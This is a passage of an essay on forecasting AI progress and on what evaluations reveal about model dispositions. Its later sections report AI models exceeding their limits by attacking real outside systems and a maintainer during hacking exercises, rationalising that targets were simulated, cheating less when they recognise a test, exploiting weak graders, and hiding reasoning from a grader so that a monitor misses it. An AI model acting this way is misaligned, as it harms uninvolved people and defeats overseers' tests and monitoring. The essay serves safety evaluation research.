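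"A little too optimistic" understates how far off the company leaders were. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18, up to three times as long. Their predictions were still more accurate than one that was off by 28 years.

METR forecast the overall trend well. In March 2025 it expected the horizon to double one to four times a year. Its later data imply about 2.8 doublings a year since 2023 and 4.1 since 2024, although some of those data are older than the forecast. But most AI researchers did not foresee that famous problems in mathematics would soon be solved. Their surprise fits Barnett and Thiergart's claim about specific capabilities, but METR's forecast shows that the overall trend was still worth following.

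### Pretraining loss

Developers can also track progress without any tasks. Before reinforcement learning, they train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This measure, also called log-perplexity, needs no answer key, which could contain errors, and no grader, which a model could fool. The best models' scores are also not yet clustered near the best possible score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for making the measure a shared standard and published OpenAI's own record.

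According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the right next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

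Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the new rate will last, based on less than a year of data at that rate.

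A commenter called gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the drop is mostly catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the drop should slow once OpenAI has caught up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact.

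Anthropic's loss curve gives some evidence that the change is real and not confined to OpenAI. Kaplan published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different text, so their figures aren't comparable.

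The larger problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the training that produces reasoning models. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone forecasting from loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

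In 2026 the reverse has happened. Loss has fallen much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index has sped up to match. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a METR research note, which has had less review than METR's reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and progress on that can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss. OpenAI's models may have relied on different mixtures of lower loss and better token use at different times. If so, a forecast needs both measures, and forecasters can't yet use a sharp fall in loss to predict which tasks the next model will do.

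### Research acceleration at Anthropic

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever drove it will continue at the same pace. That assumption fails if AI starts to speed up AI research. METR examined whether this is happening at Anthropic, with access to internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

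Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also relies partly on benchmarks, since one piece of the public evidence is that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

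In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation for that rise. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit later. No one attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much.

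This is a serious alternative explanation for the public data, though METR saw much more than that. If reasoning training caused a one-off change of slope, Anthropic's models should now improve at a steady, faster rate, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising. At a steady doubled pace, twelve months would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If, starting from that doubled pace, the pace also doubled every six months, twelve months would bring more than four years of progress.

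### Would human evaluation forecast better?

Human evaluation can require fewer assumptions to get from a test result to a forecast. For example, a forecast that clients will accept half of an agent's freelance work is easier to base on past acceptance than on multiple-choice scores. People can also assess the open-ended work that automatic graders leave out. METR's November update would have looked much more uniformly impressive without the tasks its staff judged.

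Human evaluation is weaker at measuring the trend. Suppose a panel tests two successive models, a year apart, on 50 tasks each, and both score near 50%. If the measured gain is one unit on the ability scale used above, its 95% range is about 0.2 to 1.8 units. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would narrow the range to about 0.8 to 1.2. The range for human judgement widens further if the second panel has different members or stricter standards.

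Scores from human evaluation also follow an S-curve. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. A straight line through those points predicts about 22% for November, and an S-curve predicts about 31%. The actual score was 41.3%. The S-curve was closer but still too low, and changes in harness and budget make the three actual scores hard to compare. Forecasting is also hard when the score is zero. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which shows what those models did badly, but not whether the first useful one is three months or five years away.

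Asking people directly how much AI helps them is quicker but less reliable. METR (2026) collected such reports in a July post. Anthropic reported a self-reported productivity gain of about four times in its documentation for its model Mythos Preview, and METR found a gain of about two times in a survey. Both advised great caution about these figures. Four of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. Even if the 18 were a random sample of researchers, the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 9% to 45% of all researchers holding that view. There is good reason to treat these numbers as opinions, because programmers in METR's own trial felt faster when they were slower.

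Human evaluation therefore seems better for choosing which capabilities to forecast, and large automatic tests for estimating how fast they are changing. A single open-world run can add evidence that neither trend provides. An expensive success with some human help, such as the agent's app in Apple's store, gives a lower bound on what agents can do now and is a fairly good sign of what they will soon do cheaply.

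### How quickly the effects follow

Even a perfect forecast of capabilities would not show how soon work and daily life will change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do. They think AI is transformative, expect it to keep improving rapidly, and take seriously the idea that it may automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended work, much of which an organisation has to rearrange before it benefits. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's weak results on tasks that need judgement, and that he welcomed the more creative tests.

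On the other side, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz takes METR's report to mean that there are no clear bottlenecks. On this view, slow adoption elsewhere is little reassurance, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research at once, without having to persuade outside customers. Hospitals and law firms might take a decade to reorganise, but the systems resulting from that research might then do much of the work of reorganising them.

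For the economy as a whole, the record so far better fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. Models exceeded nearly every forecast of their abilities, but forecasters were right that GDP and employment would show no large effects. Adoption has been slower than technical progress, though faster than forecasters expected. By Todd's figures, 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected, and revenue also grew faster than they had predicted.

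Much of the disagreement is about whether AI research is one of the open-ended jobs that models do badly. Choosing a promising research direction is hard to check automatically, and Newsroom America cites it as an example of work that is hard to train with reinforcement learning. If such choices limit progress, then faster coding and experiments will help less and less, and the acceleration should level off. If researchers can instead try thousands of ideas and keep whatever lowers the loss, they may need much less judgement. If progress sped up at a company that had already made its gains from reasoning training, that would be considerable evidence that trial and error can replace much of this judgement.

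## What test results say about a model's intentions

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not show how the model will use them. A model that can find flaws in software can report them or exploit them, and its score on a test of finding flaws is the same either way. People often describe this as a question about the model's intentions. The word suggests conscious plans, but in a more modest sense, a model has an intention if it has a stable disposition to pursue certain outcomes across situations, whether or not it has a mind. A chess program intends to win in this sense. A model with such a disposition looks for another route to the outcome when one closes, and it still pursues the same outcome when somebody rewords the task.

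A reasoning score carries no information about such a disposition. Let $D_1$ be a careful disposition and $D_2$ a reckless one. By Bayes' rule, a score $S$ changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(D_2\mid S)}{P(D_1\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid D_2)}{P(S\mid D_1)}\times\frac{P(D_2)}{P(D_1)}.$$

A careful model and a reckless model of equal ability are equally likely to score 82% on a set of science questions, so that score does not change the odds that a model is careful rather than reckless. The exception is a model that deliberately underperforms to hide an ability, but the low score alone would not reveal that it had done so.

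A model can match another's ability yet be far less inclined to misuse it, as two of Anthropic's Mythos models show. Mythos models are versions of the company's Fable models with fewer safeguards, offered to vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model does at least as well as Mythos 5 on the company's hacking tests. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

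### One clean record, several dispositions

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a simulation with 100 scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, but the model can also attack someone uninvolved in the exercise. The researchers read the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back when they did.

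| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
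| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect record. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. In another experiment that supports this, researchers took the record of a real incident, stopped it just before an attack, and had different models carry on from there. GPT-5.5 often continued with the attack or prepared for it, while Opus 5.5 never did.

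### What 300 clean runs can establish

If a model fails in a share $p$ of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, so its failure rate is below about 1%. The bound for GPT-5.5 is 0.6%, which is lower only because the researchers ran it more often. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure.

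The 300 runs are also not fully independent, because each of the 100 scenarios was run three times. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 3%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose that a share $w$ of real use resembles the test, and that nobody has tested the rest. The overall failure rate is

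$$r=w\,r_{\text{tested}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{untested}}.$$

With $w=99\%$ and 300 clean runs, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate is about 2%, because the model could fail every time in the untested 1% of cases. More tests of the same kind can't bring that limit below 1%. Untested cases can be hard to identify in advance. Anthropic reports that before its models attacked real systems in 2026, it had never tested them on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

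### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell tests from real use creates a gap of this kind by itself. Suppose that evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being reckless. A careful model never breaks the rules, while a reckless one breaks them in 10% of runs, except when it recognises a test and behaves well. If it recognises a share $a$ of tests, then after $n$ clean runs the chance that the model is reckless is

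$$P(\text{reckless}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{0.2\,\big(1-0.1(1-a)\big)^n}{0.2\,\big(1-0.1(1-a)\big)^n+0.8}.$$

| Share of tests it recognises | After 30 clean runs | After 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | nearly 0% |
| 50% | 5% | nearly 0% |
| 90% | 16% | 1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the model behaves well in tests whatever its disposition, so passing any number of them gives no evidence about that disposition. In the other rows, recognition only increases the number of runs needed, by a factor of ten if the model recognises 90% of tests. This assumes that the tests it doesn't recognise are a fair sample of the situations in which it might misbehave. That may not be true, because the model might fail to recognise tests mainly when the tasks are easy and give it no reason to misbehave.

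Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model's awareness that its surroundings are simulated from its awareness that someone is testing its conduct. The first may lead a model to carry out attacks that it would refuse if they could hurt someone, and the second may lead it to refuse attacks that it would otherwise carry out.

### How often models recognise tests

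In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 datasets covering both, and asked models to classify each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The experiment shows what models can work out when asked, but they may not consider the question during ordinary work.

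Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they were also much more aware that someone might be testing their conduct, so the researchers can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better dispositions.

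In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident because they could not be confident about what its behaviour meant.

Models can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic had an investigator review records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, using tools that read the model's internal activity, and had a judge score each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

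These figures can't be compared directly because the 2% covers written remarks, the 45% covers answers to a question, and the 43% covers internal signs that the judge connected to a choice. Ulurmak and Kurban argue more generally that claims about evaluation awareness need stated conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

The blogger cheema's main complaint is that the 43% doesn't show in which direction awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. That change is what matters, because a model could notice every test and still behave as it would anywhere else, and its test results would then be usable.

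One way to measure that change is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one sentence to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%.

The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, because it comes from one artificial task and a few days' work. The added sentence may also have hinted that conduct mattered, and a conscientious employee might respond to such a hint too. But across a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. After looking more closely at Fable 5.2's work, including an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, peralice nevertheless suspects that it lies and exploits weak graders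 about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of the gap between the two rates reflects Fable 5.2's better ability to spot traps rather than greater honesty.

### Anthropic's change of mind

Incidents outside a simulation avoid part of this problem because the model has acted on the real world. But they are rare, and people study them because something went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them.

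In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described it that way. In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone.

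The new assessment relies heavily on edited replays, in which the investigators took the record of an incident up to some point, changed one piece of evidence, and let the model continue from there many times. If an intention is a disposition, this is a sensible way to look for one, because it shows which changes in the situation alter what the model does.

Opus 4.7 had attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. When asked during replays whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said it had permission 75% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model still engaged it in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A direct note from the operator stopped it altogether. Opus 4.7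 thus seems to have been willing to respect a prohibition but not to check whether one applied, since it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays.

Mythos 5 responded differently. When it chose its plan, added evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real, or at least hedged, from about 11% to 88%. But it still took steps outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence. Only an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

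The investigators also showed each piece of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies judged that 79% of it indicated a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said this for 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently when it had a task to finish.

A third model, which Anthropic uses internally, stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck rather than a good disposition, because in replays from that point the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model did better in other replays. When the instructions offered a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time shortly after its original target had gone offline.

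Anthropic concludes that its models pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It found no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the exercise.

Several explanations remain for Mythos 5's behavior. It may have sincerely but wrongly believed that everything was simulated, it may not have cared, or it may have had doubts and found reasons to dismiss them. Sincere belief doesn't fit well with the replays in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real and attacked just as often. It did stop when it was certain the internet was real, which is hard to square with complete indifference. The replays best fit a model that gives very little weight to a mere possibility of harm, but this describes its behavior and doesn't settle what, if anything, it believed.

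Another result raises doubts about whether Mythos 5 had a single stable disposition. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

UK AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, during tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent). In the worst case, it targeted a software project's maintainer. No harm resulted.

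The institute was at first more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers saying they were unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) announced the results of the longer investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues.

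Researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding as many as 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real outsider. With each version, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person, and separately let it continue its task while another model simulated the results of its actions.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with 16 facts, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so by the $3/n$ rule its chance of stopping was below about 12%. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

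Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is completing the task.

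The cause is less certain. Training may have improved the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct in long, difficult tasks. It may also have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion helps to finish the task. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Whether a model's actions contradict its statements depends partly on what it is asked. Six of seven models continued attacks that they said would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three of them. The replays were simulations, so a model that called its surroundings fake was right, though Mythos 5 had been wrong about this in the original incident. Anthropic's own simulations have the same weakness. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, but it did not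 state in any of those runs that both the systems and the people were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is good advice, since the incidents show that models can say so when it is false. The paper also cites an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often its models show such awareness during real use inside the company.

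### Reading the model's reasoning

Investigators learned much of this by reading what the models wrote before acting. Without that text, UK AISI could not have distinguished models that held back on principle from those that ran into practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues call the text crucial to understanding the incident.

Inferring a model's intentions from its written reasoning is harder than marking a proof, because the reasoning must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the model's action. A referee can check a proof without knowing whether it reflects how the model found the result.

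Researchers can test faithfulness by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an experiment that added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The written reasoning often gave some other justification. Because these were small hints on test questions, the percentages are weak evidence about long tasks, but they show that a coherent explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

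IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a later case, from training, in which the model reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from detecting its actions but wrote none of this in its visible notes. A person who read only the notes would have missed this reasoning.

Written reasoning can also mislead a reader who has all of it. Anthropic tested its after-the-fact monitor, a model that looks for dangerous conduct, on the Mythos 5 incident. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's July report shows that written reasoning can mislead human readers too.

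In the incident with the internal model, by contrast, the same monitor would have caught the problem only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. A sensible rule is to judge the actions first without the reasoning, then see what the reasoning adds. An admission of harm is strong evidence because it counts against what the model is doing, while an excuse should count for much less.

Evaluators may also have less reasoning to read. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study from November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that relationship holds, the recent fast fall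 in pretraining loss will make written reasoning a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on the model's output. Anthropic used two interpretability tools to study the Mythos 5 incident. One produces a short description of what the activity seems to represent. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

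Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text showed no doubt that they were simulated. The second tool found signs of uncertainty, such as activity typical of "probably" or "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest that the model was less sure than its text implied.

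Anthropic is right to treat them as weak evidence. The first tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and when it describes a model as "building a justification for continuing", it may only be describing the text, which does argue for continuing. In 210 answers, the internal model wrote that it would not attack real targets but carried on with its task, and the tool gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of them. It gave no reliable signs in a comparison group of answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. Ten cases are few, but the contrast makes it less likely that the signs are purely an artefact.

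Anthropic's investigators currently trust a model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than interpretability tools, mainly because researchers have more experience with that evidence. Interpretability may become more important if models write down less of their reasoning. To rely on it, evaluators will need to know how often the tools detect a real disposition and how often they give a false positive.

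### Can varied evidence add up?

Some researchers think behavioural tests can never be enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing a test does not set an upper limit on a model's ability. A similar argument applies to dispositions, because a model could pass every test in any finite set and still be disposed to misbehave elsewhere. A capable model that recognises tests could have such a disposition without anyone noticing, and more tests of the same kind would not expose it.

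This is correct as a point about proof, but people who decide whether to release a model need a probability, and several imperfect kinds of evidence can change that probability a good deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines such evidence to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in its models. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and its tests of their conduct. Anthropic judges that each kind of evidence, taken alone, suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

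Combining different kinds of such evidence helps less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a bad disposition, and each of four pieces of evidence divides the odds by three. If the pieces are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. But if all four would look equally good for a model that behaves well only when watched, they count as roughly one piece, and the chance falls only to 8%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

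Testing a model deliberately trained to behave badly can show whether the test detects anything. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit its graders, then tested it and eight ordinary models in a simulated attack scenario. The altered version attacked in 38% of runs and the others in none. A model with the same disposition would have less than a 1% chance of ten clean runs, so the ordinary models' record is good evidence that they don't share it. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about models that hide their disposition, since nothing suggests that the altered model was trying to hide its own.

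Because of the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September system card for Mythos 5.1. This supports the cumulative approach, because new evidence changed the conclusion, but it also suggests that Anthropic had been too confident earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

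A model's recognition of tests can affect its test results, but it doesn't affect evidence from training records in the same way. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. The version without this practice did slightly worse on tests of conduct, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.
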